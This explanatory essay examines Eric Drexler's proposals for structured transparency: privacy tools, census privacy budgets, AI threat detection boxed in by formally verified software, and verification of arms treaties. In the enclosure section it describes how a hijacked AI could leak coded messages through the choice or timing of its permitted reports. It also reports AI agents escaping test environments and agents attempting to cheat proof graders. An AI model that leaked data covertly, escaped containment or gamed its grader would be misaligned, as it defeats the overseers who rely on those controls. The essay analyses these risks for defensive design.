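# Structured transparency and AI-enabled verification in Eric Drexler's AI Prospects

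## What is structured transparency, and what was Drexler's part in it?

Structured transparency is an approach to handling sensitive information. The people who design a system decide in advance who may learn what, when and for which use, then build technical, legal or physical controls to enforce those decisions. The approach addresses a problem that hospitals, tax offices, police forces and armies all face. They need one fact from a large body of data, and the usual way to get it is to take all the data.

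Eric Drexler, who named the approach, first worked on nanotechnology. According to his biography, *About the Author*, he published a paper on molecular engineering in 1981, later held a research post at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and now studies the geopolitics of advanced AI at RAND Europe, a policy research institute. In *AI Prospects*, his series of Substack essays, he forecasts that AI and the technologies it speeds up will allow better trade-offs among security, openness and privacy. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his retrospective on the first twenty-seven articles, he describes his method as conditional analysis, which means assuming that things have gone well and working backwards to what that would have required. He does not offer the results as predictions. An admirer warns in the Substack guide *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* that the essays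 are abstract and dense, and that they mostly leave aside some large questions, such as how the world Drexler describes might go badly wrong.

The fullest account of structured transparency is a paper by Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. Two of its examples need no computer. In a secret ballot, the public learns the totals but not how each person voted. A police officer with a bomb-sniffing dog learns whether a bag holds explosives without learning about any letters or medicines inside. Without the dog, the officer has to open the bag and see everything, or leave it shut and learn nothing.

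### Five components and three obstacles

Trask and colleagues divide the work of such arrangements into five components, which an ordinary posted letter can illustrate.

- **Input privacy** means that the people who carry or process information cannot read it. A sealed envelope does this for a letter.
- **Output privacy** limits what the recipient can work out from the message about things the sender meant to keep back. A careful writer protects it by leaving out telling details.
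- **Input verification** lets the recipient check that what went in is genuine, as a signature does.
- **Output verification** lets someone check that the process ran properly. For a letter, that means the right pages arrived with the seal unbroken.
- **Flow governance** settles who sets the rules and who can change them. In the post, laws against opening other people's mail do much of this, and so do locks on letterboxes.

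Three obstacles make these hard to achieve together. The first is copying, because once a sender shares information, they can no longer control what the recipient does with it. The second is bundling, where sharing one fact means sharing others with it. A barman needs to know only that a customer is old enough to drink, but a driver's licence also shows a name and an address. The customer cannot cut out the date of birth and show only that, because it proves nothing without the rest of the card.

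Recursive oversight is the old problem of who watches the overseer. A tax auditor looking for fraud must read the accounts in detail, and could then misuse them. Someone appointed to check the auditor would see the same accounts and could misuse them too.

Privacy-enhancing technologies, many of them cryptographic, allow people to use or check data without fully revealing it. Five of them recur in this literature:

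- Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise to published results, so that no single person's record changes them much, and it serves output privacy.
- Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result while each keeps its own data hidden from the others, which serves input privacy and, because the parties must cooperate for anything to happen, flow governance.
- Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data that stays encrypted throughout, and it serves input privacy.
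- A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond its truth, which serves input verification and can serve output verification too.
- A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor meant to hide data and code even from the machine's owner, and it serves mainly input privacy.

With tools like these, the customer in the bar could use a cryptographic signature to prove they are over eighteen without revealing their address. An auditor could run agreed fraud tests on accounts that stay encrypted, and see only the results. Trask and colleagues describe input verification as perhaps the most promising and least used of the technical tools. They write that it already works at scale for simple messages, but few people adopt it because few know of it or have convenient software.

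### Where the idea and the name came from

The idea predates the term "structured transparency". Ben Garfinkel, later a co-author of the paper, described the idea without using the term in a 2018 talk on surveillance at the Effective Altruism Global conference in San Francisco. He argued that people spend too much effort debating how much privacy to give up for how much security, and too little on technical ways to reduce the trade-off. His examples included the sniffer dog and a robber who strikes several banks. To find the robber, police would traditionally collect the records of every phone near each bank, covering tens of thousands of people, and look for a number that recurs. Garfinkel pointed to a 2014 paper that showed how to extract only the names common to all the lists. He also described a method for finding mismatches between companies' tax records without collecting the records,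 which he believed the Estonian government had used. At the end he suggested that the same thinking could help states check compliance with arms agreements.

In their acknowledgements, Trask and colleagues thank Drexler for proposing the name "structured transparency" and for feedback on early attempts to formalise the idea. They do not credit him there with the five components. An earlier byline omits him, but the later author list in the paper's catalogue record includes him, in an entry that runs his name together with Garfinkel's. That list also includes Teddy Collins, Iason Gabriel and William Isaac, whom the acknowledgements also thank, so several people who helped with the paper seem to have been made authors later.

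The team also rewrote its abstract after December 2020, making it more cautious. The Centre for the Governance of AI's page for the paper still carries the original, in which the team called the barriers "less fundamental than they often appear" and expected new technology to reduce the trade-offs substantially in some fields. The new abstract puts the copy problem first, and the team states that it "is not solvable". The team now claims only that researchers in scattered fields have dealt with parts of the problems that make copying worse. It lists three such problems: bundling, recursive enforcement and a new one, the edit problem, which arises because whoever holds information can alter it.

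The two abstracts conflict less than they seem to. The tools can reduce what a recipient receives, though no cryptography can make the recipient forget what it has already received.

Some of the same researchers later applied the framework to AI oversight. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, recommended treating the various aims of oversight as one system of information flows, because choosing tools piecemeal leaves gaps. It is also useful to read Drexler's own list as one system.

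### Drexler's six tools

Drexler set out his version in *Security without Dystopia*, which the *AI Prospects* archive dates to 25 July 2024. He uses the term "transparency structure" for a particular system built from several controls on information flow, and he names six building blocks for it. He links to the 2020 paper but does not sort his tools by its components, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

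| Tool | What it does | Component it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction and anonymization | Strips out identifying details and keeps the data useful | Output privacy |
| Rate control | Caps the number of questions with a query budget | Output privacy |
| Query filtering | Admits some kinds of question and blocks others | Output privacy, flow governance |
| Time windows | Opens data for a set period, or delays access to it | Flow governance |
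| Pattern discovery | AI searches rich data inside a secured system and reports only permitted findings | Input privacy, output privacy |
| Revocable permissions | Overseers can withdraw or widen access, and sensitive steps can require several key-holders | Flow governance |

Most of these are familiar from ordinary data protection, and they work better together than alone. An agency limited to a hundred questions a month can follow a hundred leads, and Drexler argues that such a query budget can block mass surveillance. But the budget works only if a filter also stops the agency from asking one question about everybody in the country. Redaction is not enough alone either. Trask and colleagues note that someone with enough other information can sometimes reverse it.

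Drexler's main addition is pattern discovery. The auditor in the 2020 paper runs targeted tests specified beforehand. Drexler envisions an AI system that has access to raw data and can follow any clue, while people outside it see only a filtered report. He bases his design for detecting domestic threats on this forecast of what advanced AI could do.

The list has no tool for checking that the inputs are true. If a bank feeds falsified transactions into the secured system, even the most capable AI may search them correctly and report nothing wrong. This omission matters more between hostile states, because each has reason to falsify what it shows. Drexler wants transparency structures to work there too, and he counts Cold War inspections among the precedents. When he restates the toolkit in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he pairs pattern discovery with governance of what the system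 flags and reports, but still includes no check on inputs.

Drexler's series offers somewhat more on output verification. He argues that openness about how people design, build and run these systems can help distrustful parties accept them. Elsewhere in the series, he expects AI to write software together with mathematical proofs that it is correct. Such proofs could show that a program handles its data as promised, but not whether someone had falsified the data.

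The two texts also treat purposes differently. Trask and colleagues call their tools "morally agnostic". They imagine a malevolent company that trains an algorithm on people's online activity, keeps every record encrypted, applies differential privacy correctly, and then uses what it learns to manipulate those same people. Every information flow in that scheme is properly controlled. Whether a flow is ideal depends on whom it is ideal for, and Trask and colleagues leave that question open. Drexler assumes an answer when he writes of serving "legitimate security needs without granting abusable powers". He adds that the government bodies in his examples are themselves subject to oversight, but none of the six tools can determine what counts as legitimate.

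### The census as a test

Drexler says that transparency structures already exist, and gives five examples: fraud monitoring at banks, exchanges of health records, the data that internet providers retain, business analytics under European privacy law, and the census. He claims that limits on the types and numbers of queries, together with anonymization, allow the use of census data "while mathematically guaranteeing individual privacy". That claim is easy to check for the 2020 US census because the government published the number on which the guarantee depends.

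The guarantee came from differential privacy, so the noise did the work that Drexler credits to query limits and anonymization. In the notation of the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), the basic form of the promise is

P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ E)

Here x is the full set of records, x′ is the same set with one person's record removed, M is the procedure that adds the noise, and E is any result it might produce. The inequality means that a published result can be at most e^ε times as likely with a person's record in the data as without it, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy-loss budget. In its *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019), the Census Bureau explained that a budget of zero gives perfect privacy and low accuracy, and an infinite budget gives the reverse. Each statistic released uses up some of the budget, so it is similar to Drexler's query budget but measured more exactly.

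In June 2021 the Census Bureau (2021) set the budget at ε = 19.61 for the redistricting data, which states use to draw electoral districts. It allotted 17.14 to the file on persons and 2.47 to housing. A trial version two months earlier had used 12.2. The Bureau raised the figure because data users wanted better accuracy, especially in population counts and in statistics on race and ethnicity.

The cap grows exponentially with ε. At ε = 0.25, the value used in an early test of the system, it is about 1.28. At 12.2 it is about 200,000, and at 19.61 about 330 million. Suppose a landlord thinks there is one chance in a thousand that an undeclared tenant lives in a flat. With a cap of 1.28, the published figures could raise that to at most about one in 780, whereas with a cap of 330 million, the inequality does not rule out near certainty.

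That does not mean anyone could find the tenant. The cap is a worst case over every possible result and attacker, and 19.61 is the total for many statistics, each of which uses only part of it. The Bureau also used a variant of differential privacy whose conversion into ε allows a small probability that the simple cap fails, so the 330 million indicates only the rough scale. The National Academies' panel called the guarantee relative rather than absolute and judged the actual protection at such high values "harder to know". It removed from its final text an earlier statement about what the budget implied for this ratio.

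The budget doesn't cover the totals that the Bureau published exactly, which include state populations. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) records that the Bureau excluded these "invariants" from the privacy accounting as a matter of policy. According to the National Academies, they add to the risk of disclosure.

Drexler is right that a mathematical guarantee existed, but he overstates its strength. At the budget the Bureau chose, the theorem alone guarantees an individual very little. The noise may well have protected people in practice, but that is a judgement about likely attacks, not something the theorem proves. The Bureau still had good reason to replace its older methods, which it said modern computing had made ineffective against attempts to re-identify people. The low setting would not have solved the problem either, since the Bureau told users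 of the ε = 0.25 test that such a small budget had made the data useless to them.

The example has since become outdated in another way. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that a Trump administration order had banned the Bureau from using statistical noise to protect privacy. The weak point was flow governance, because the officials who controlled the system could forbid its central tool. The Bureau still has a legal duty of confidentiality, but it has lost one of the main ways to meet it while publishing detailed figures. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families warned in *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) that health researchers could lose data they depend on. In August, Bureau officials conceded that the ban would make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points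 Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

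## How could AI search secret data and report only what is permitted?

Drexler wants transparency structures to find a few dangerous people in data about everybody while revealing as little as possible to investigators about anyone else. This is harder than publishing figures about groups, as the Census Bureau does. *Security without Dystopia* sketches a proposed system for detecting domestic threats such as hijackings, bombs and bioterrorism, but gives no working example.

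Suppose a man orders laboratory equipment from one firm and DNA fragments from another, then rents a storage unit under a false name. No single record looks alarming. AI systems inside an information-security boundary read all of these records and connect them. They may follow any clue, but they can send out only a specific threat identifier, such as a case number and the type of threat. Investigators can then ask a limited number of case-focused questions of the data, set by a query budget, such as whether the same customer has bought protective clothing. If the answers amount to substantial evidence of a serious threat, broader records become available, a step Drexler compares to issuing a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. Officials who can act receive only the information that bears on the case.

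The comparison with a subpoena fits the later stages better than the start. Police normally need some reason to suspect a person before they demand records, whereas in Drexler's design an AI reads everyone's records to find grounds for suspicion. Drexler also doesn't say who decides whether evidence is "substantial", or what happens to people the AI flags by mistake.

### Why Drexler says nobody has to trust the AI

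Drexler's answer to the problem of trust relies on formal verification, which he discusses in his June 2024 essay *Breaking Software Bottlenecks*. Formal verification means proving mathematically that software meets its written specification. An AI system writes a program together with such a proof, and a proof checker accepts or rejects it. If the checker rejects the proof, the AI tries again, so a bad attempt only wastes time. Drexler adds that this clear test of success suits reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produced strong Go programs. Because the checker is a small, simple and predictable program, he writes, there is "no need to trust opaque software or the AI systems themselves".

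That argument covers the AI that writes the software but not the AI that searches the data, because nobody can write a formal specification of what a plotter looks like. Drexler's solution is to enclose this unproved AI in formally verified software.

The enclosure uses the object-capability model, in which a program can read a file or send a message only if it holds a "capability", an unforgeable token that permits that action. The searching AI would hold capabilities to read the data and to pass evidence to a reporting program, but none for the internet or for a disk that outsiders can read. The reporting program would have the only channel out, and a proof would show that it releases nothing the privacy rules forbid.

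Part of this exists in the seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, which applies the object-capability model to the programs running on it. Its developers have proved the kernel correct down to the machine instructions. In a correctly configured system, programs can interact only through explicitly granted capabilities.

Such an enclosure protects confidentiality, but it can't make the search accurate. The AI may overlook a plot and report nothing, or name an innocent person in a well-formed report that the reporting program passes on. A hijacked AI could also use permitted reports to send coded messages to an accomplice. If each report names one person out of 50 million, the choice of name can carry about 26 bits, so a thousand reports could carry about three kilobytes, roughly a page of text. Capping the number of reports would reduce how much the AI could send this way, but wouldn't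 stop it entirely.

Drexler concedes several other limits. A proof guarantees only what its specification states, and only if the hardware behaves as its designers intended. The seL4 kernel keeps one program's data secret from another only if the processor allows no timing attacks, in which a program infers another's secrets from how long operations take. Memory chips can leak charge, and an attack called RowHammer exploits this by accessing some memory cells so rapidly that neighbouring ones change value. A factory could also make a chip that differs from its design, and Drexler says today's supply chains leave "a non-trivial attack surface". He hopes that atomically precise manufacturing will one day make the physical product checkable too, but describes that prospect as "not yet credible". Later in the same essay he writes that formal methods can make AI-generated code "absolutely trustworthy",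 which is true only if all these conditions are met.

### What AI can prove in 2026

When Drexler wrote, the main obstacle was the cost of proving software correct. The original proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. According to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025), each line of code required 23 lines of proof and half a day of expert work. He forecast that AI would make such proofs far cheaper, and that the hard part would then be deciding what to prove.

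The evidence from 2026 supports him on both points. In February, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported that a small model that can run on an organisation's own computers had proved 51.67% of 660 important seL4 theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06%, on a different selection of seL4 theorems. By July, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, had given whole lemmas to a general coding agent and let it choose its own approach. It proved every lemma they targeted without an expert's help, including all 318 in one library where earlier AI provers had proved barely one theorem in eight.

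Two larger projects followed in the autumn. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude took a few weeks to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, the proofs show that, within a model of the computer, programs entered at 239 specified points will exit normally for any input under 64 megabytes. They do not rule out other kinds of bug, and a program that never crashes can still disclose a secret.

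The work closest to Drexler's needs concerns Signal, the encrypted messaging service. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove properties of Signal's machine code, such as authentication and the secrecy of the opening handshake, in which two devices agree on keys. Because the proofs are about machine code, they do not depend on trusting a compiler. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but people have to trust only about 26,000 lines, which state what the agents had to prove and how the processor behaves. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover one-to-one sessions and messaging rather than the whole Signal library. They are still strong evidence that AI could prove a reporting program correct, since such a program could be much smaller than Signal.

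AI has also begun to write new software and its proof together, as Drexler proposes. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 43 multi-part projects with specifications already written. With 90 minutes per project, the best agent finished 27, although it met 87.3% of the individual specifications. Of the specifications it failed, the grader rejected 14% because the agent had tried to cheat. When given the code and asked only for proofs, the best agent finished 25 projects, while two of the weaker ones finished more than before. The weaker agents were still writing proofs when time ran out, and newer models have since overtaken the ones in this test.

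Writing correct specifications is the harder problem. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real software faults. The model fixed 85.0% of them unaided and 95.1% when given a correct formal specification. It did no better than unaided when it had to write its own specification, and only 56% of those specifications passed an audit. Most of the specifications that failed constrained only part of the required behaviour.

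A reporting program could fail in the same way. Its specification might require each report to contain one identifier and no free text, but omit any rule about when the AI may send reports. The program could then meet its specification while the AI leaked information through the timing of its reports. Drexler expects AI to help people explore such choices, and he also wants institutions to deliberate formally when the choices concern security systems. That seems right, because "release only relevant evidence" is a legal judgement that someone must turn into exact rules before anyone can prove that a program follows it.

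The small proof checker has also needed safeguards. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including the kernel that checks proofs in Lean, the widely used proof system de Moura created. Lean's developers have added four more checkers, so users can run a proof through all of them. Claude wrote one of these and proved it consistent, under heavy human supervision. The added checkers weaken Drexler's wording more than his argument, because a false proof would now have to get past several separately built programs.

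Other faults lie outside the checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-generated proof code needs further tests before people can rely on the claim that Lean has checked it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how running a proved compression program on many test inputs revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that the program needs to run.

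### The owner of the machine

Proofs about software hold only if the computer runs the software faithfully. In Drexler's design, that computer might belong to a security agency, the party that most needs restraining. Secure enclaves are meant to hide data from the computer's owner.

Attacks published in autumn 2025 showed that current enclaves fall well short of secure. *Battering RAM*, by De Meulemeester and colleagues, described a circuit costing about $50 that sits between the processor and its memory. The circuit behaves normally while the machine starts up and passes its checks, then redirects memory traffic so that an attacker can capture encrypted data and replay it. This broke enclave protections from both Intel and AMD. *TEE.fail*, by a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, followed with an attack that worked on newer memory and used equipment costing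 under $1,000. It extracted the keys that an enclave uses to prove to outsiders that it is genuine. Someone with those keys can make an unprotected machine pass as a secure enclave.

Both attacks require physical access, and the chip makers do not promise protection against that. This is reasonable when the machines belong to a cloud company with guarded buildings and a reputation to protect, but it is a poor fit for Drexler's case, where the people with physical access may have a motive to cheat. Independent custodians could hold the machines instead, but the public would then rely on guards and inspections as well as on mathematics.

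The boundary must also stop the AI inside it from breaking out. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) recounts how AI agents escaped test environments in 2026 and hacked other organisations' systems.

Practical projects have a narrower aim. Bluemke and colleagues describe a plan by Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand to let outside researchers audit the companies' recommendation algorithms. The researchers would use PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, which would let the companies keep the algorithms private. In 2023 this was still only a plan. Bluemke and colleagues also suggest that access to especially sensitive models could require approval from several parties. In the planned audit, researchers would ask agreed questions about a known system, so it would test the controls on access but not Drexler's larger idea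 of an AI that searches raw data for anything suspicious.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even if every proof is sound and every machine is secure, the design still has to find rare people in a large population. The numbers that follow are invented.

If a country of 50 million people contains 500 plotters, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will produce 450 true flags and about 50,000 false ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred will point to a plotter. If investigators can make only 1,000 follow-up queries, use one per person and choose among the flags at random, they will investigate about nine plotters and 991 innocent people, and miss the other 491 plotters.

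| Innocent people wrongly flagged | False flags | True flags | Plotters reached with 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 50,000 | 450 | about 9 |
| 0.01% | about 5,000 | 450 | about 83 |
| 0.001% | about 500 | 450 | 450 |

Raising the cap to about 50,450 queries would let the agency follow every flag from the first detector and find all 450 plotters, investigating 112 people for each plotter found. But if its officials turned corrupt, the higher cap would also let them look into 50,000 people. Only a more precise detector would let the agency find more plotters without also allowing more abuse. In this example, 1,000 queries are enough to follow every flag only if the detector wrongly flags no more than about one innocent person in 90,000.

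Random choice is a pessimistic assumption, because a good detector would rank its flags and investigators would start at the top. A second test could help even more. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, it would cut the list to 405 plotters and about 50 innocent people. But the mistakes would probably overlap. A vaccine researcher who buys unusual materials may also travel to unusual places and write to other people who handle pathogens, so both tests could flag the same researcher. Drexler is betting that AI with access to rich data will tell such people apart from plotters. He may be right, but plots are so rare that an agency would have few real cases for measuring how many its detector catches.

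Even a strict limit on queries leaves room for targeted abuse. A thousand queries are too few to cover a population, but they could cover every opposition politician and prominent journalist in a country. The rule that queries must relate to a flagged case protects against this, so the protection depends on whoever controls what the AI may flag.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

Apple came close to building a narrow version of such a system. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to iCloud with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. Encryption would hide the results from Apple until an account had about thirty matches. Staff would then review the matching images before reporting anyone. As in Drexler's design, a machine would search everyone's data, and enough evidence would allow access to more of it.

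Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. It could aim for such precision because the phones would look only for copies of known images, a method that can't detect a new plot because there is no existing fingerprint to match. But within weeks, outsiders extracted the matching software and made unrelated images that shared a fingerprint.

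*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, raised the most important objection, that a system able to search phones for one kind of content could search for others once a government demanded it. Only the list of fingerprints would have to change, and users could not see what was on it. Apple replied that it would refuse such demands and would use only fingerprints supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in different countries, so that no single government could add an image. But it abandoned the plan in December 2022, and the following year its head of user privacy warned, as the critics had, that scanning for one type of content could open the way to bulk surveillance.

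Drexler would reply with his revocable permissions, under which an abusive agency could lose its access and a sensitive step could require several key-holders. Formal verification would add a proof that the program refuses any new search category without the required signatures, which Apple's users lacked. A single official could not then widen the search in secret.

The protection lasts only as long as the key-holders stay independent of each other. If a new search needs three signatures out of five, a government that appoints three of the signatories can approve any search it wants, and the program will run it as designed. Drexler's permissions can also be loosened as well as tightened, because he wants overseers to be able to unlock deeper investigation when a threat appears, and the pressure to unlock more would be intense after an attack.

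In a footnote to *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay on pressing rival states towards mutual security, Drexler imagines advanced AI that monitors gene synthesis everywhere and steps in to stop anyone making a pandemic organism. He concedes that this level of power to intervene "immediately suggests dystopian prospects". His concern there is AI that can act on what it monitors, whereas in the domestic system humans receive the reports and decide what to do. He responds that dystopian prospects have many possible sources, and that any realistic way of governing transparency and power will need advanced AI. The footnote does not explain how that governance would work.

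## How could rivals verify arms limits without giving up their secrets?

Rival states have no authority above them to punish abuse of a transparency structure, as a court or parliament can within one country. Each also has reason to hide its own weapons and exploit whatever it learns about the other's. Drexler argues in *Security without Dystopia* that even hostile states often gain from revealing some things if they can keep others secret. As precedents, he cites three measures that he says the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to: surveillance flights over military facilities, inspections of missile sites and factories, and leaving missile silos visible to satellites. He is right about the inspections, but he is wrong about who agreed to the flights and imprecise about the silos.

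### Flights, inspections and silos

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), President Eisenhower proposed the flights in 1955, at the height of the Cold War, and the Soviet Union refused because it considered them equivalent to espionage. The United States, Canada and 22 European countries did not sign the Open Skies Treaty until March 1992, three months after the Soviet Union dissolved.

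Drexler accurately describes the limits on the flights as controls on their rate, their timing and what the sensors could see. The Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* gives a quota of 42 flights a year for the United States and the same for Russia and Belarus together. The visiting country had to give 72 hours' notice, which gave the host time to suspend sensitive exercises. The host learned the route 24 hours ahead, according to The Moscow Times (2021). It could ask for changes because of weather or safety but could not put any area off limits.

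Cameras could show details as small as 30 centimetres, infrared scanners 50 centimetres and radar three metres. That was enough to monitor forces and factories but not to recognise details of electronic equipment. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) notes that commercial satellite images were already sharper, at 25 centimetres. The host received the same images as the visitor, so it knew exactly what it had revealed.

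Members had flown about 1,500 of these missions by October 2019. But Russia restricted flights over Moscow and Kaliningrad, and the United States responded by limiting flights over Hawaii. Even without these disputes, the treaty would be a modest precedent, because most American analysts expected the flights to reveal little that satellites did not.

The inspections support Drexler better. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of land-based missiles and allowed inspections for thirteen years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) borrow from this treaty for their AI proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They explain that inspectors outside a missile factory could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to carry a banned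 missile, but could not enter the factory.

The X-rays let inspectors distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two looked the same from outside, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast interview *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, the technology policy analyst Tim Fist explains that the X-ray machine could measure a missile's diameter without showing the parts of the design that the Soviet Union wanted to protect. Later treaties also relied on inspections. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I (signed in 1991), and New START (signed in 2010) allowed each side eighteen a year.

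Verifying missile silos under the SALT I agreement of 1972 required less disclosure than Drexler suggests. He writes that the United States and the Soviet Union exposed the "contents" of their silos to satellites. In the agreement, they froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Neither side had to admit inspectors or hand anything over.

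Little of this remains in late 2026. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019. It left Open Skies in November 2020, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on Open Skies* records that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cited Russian violations. Russia left Open Skies in December 2021, which reduced the membership to 32. Russia suspended its participation in New START's transparency process in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, and the treaty's only permitted extension ran out in February 2026.

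### Information that helps an attacker

The Soviet refusal of 1955 fits a pattern that *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes to a trade-off between transparency and security. A treaty needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

In their model, one state might secretly build weapons while another watches it. The first state has no reason to cheat if

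δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that monitoring exposes a secret programme in a given period, λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in that period, and k is the programme's cost. G is how much better off the state would be with the weapons than under punishment, S is the surplus from the deal that the state stands to lose, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected profit.

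With invented values of λ = 0.1, k = 1, S = 10 and G = 50, and without the discount, monitoring must have at least a 33% chance of catching the programme in each period. A more valuable weapon, with G = 60, raises that minimum to 44%.

Beyond some level of openness, the monitoring state learns so much that it would gain more by attacking or racing ahead than by keeping the deal. If verifying the treaty requires more openness than the monitored state can safely allow, the two cannot agree, even though both would be better off with a deal.

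Coe and Vaynman's most vivid evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all of the obstruction took place at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal safety, such as his palaces and the offices of the security service that guarded him. The same service was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without also learning how Saddam was protected. He had reason to be afraid, because the United States was supporting plots against him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

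Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not armies or air forces. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

The INF negotiations are the closest thing to a test, since the same two rivals failed to reach a deal over the same missiles and then succeeded. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round it proposed access to a single factory, with a sensor to identify banned missiles, and both sides came to see the risk as small. By then, Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, so better inspection design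 was not the only change.

The arms races in these cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The stakes were therefore high, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Vaynman's later book also gives domestic politics a large role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, the book argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

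Drexler responds to this trade-off by deciding what stays hidden as carefully as what is shown. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* he calls this "constrained opacity", meaning limited concealment within an agreed inspection scheme. In a note to *Coercive Cooperation* he calls the counterpart of structured transparency "tailored opacity", and adds that uncertainty is sometimes stabilising. For example, a navy might let inspectors count its missile submarines in port but hide their positions at sea, because a rival who knew those positions could try to sink them all at once.

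Coe and Vaynman prove that, in their model, a deal is always possible when monitoring gives the watcher no military advantage. Drexler aims for this kind of monitoring but does not describe a procedure for achieving it. He forecasts that such systems will arrive after AI has made provably secure software quick to produce, because they depend on that software.

Coe and Vaynman consider a neutral human monitor that gets full access and reports only whether a state is complying. They warn that both sides would have to trust the monitor to be impartial and to keep out spies. The UN inspectors in Iraq reportedly failed to keep spies out.

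### Comparing warheads without seeing them

A treaty to dismantle nuclear warheads would need something close to constrained opacity. Inspectors must confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the measurements that could prove it would also reveal its design. In 2014 Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge proof that uses physical objects instead of calculations. It compares each warhead with a template, a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

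The method resembles laying a photographic negative over its positive, which gives an even grey if the two match. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a working version with neutrons:

1. Out of the inspector's sight, the host preloads several sets of detectors with a negative of the template. Detectors that will sit behind dense parts, where few neutrons get through, receive a high starting count.
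2. The inspector chooses at random which set to use with the template and which with the warhead under inspection.
3. Neutrons pass through each object and add to the counts.
4. If the objects match, every detector ends at the same total, apart from random noise.

Suppose the agreed total is 1,000, and the template lets 300 neutrons through at one point. The host preloads 700 there. A matching warhead adds about 300, and the inspector sees about 1,000, as at every other point. A fake that lets 400 through gives 1,100. Random noise at this level is about 32 counts, so an excess of 100 stands out. The uneven result also reveals something about how the fake differs from the real design, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

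A dishonest host could preload one set of detectors to match the fake, but the inspector might put that set behind the template, where it would give an uneven result. With two sets, the host has an even chance of escaping detection in one round and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping it in ten independent rounds. The detectors record neutrons as bubbles in a gel-like material and contain no electronics. The host therefore cannot alter them electronically after the inspector has chosen, and the inspector cannot read the preloaded pattern electronically.

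Researchers have tested this method on laboratory objects, but no treaty uses it. A newer experiment is meant to identify the materials in a warhead as well. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof-of-concept device that counts neutrons only in a few energy bands where particular isotopes absorb them. Earlier versions recorded the full spectrum, which could reveal more about the warhead's design. The new device does all its processing in a circuit of separate analogue components.

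That design choice goes against Drexler's expectation that AI will do the difficult work. The paper reports no use of machine learning. Two governments that distrust each other can examine a simple circuit more easily than a computer running a large model.

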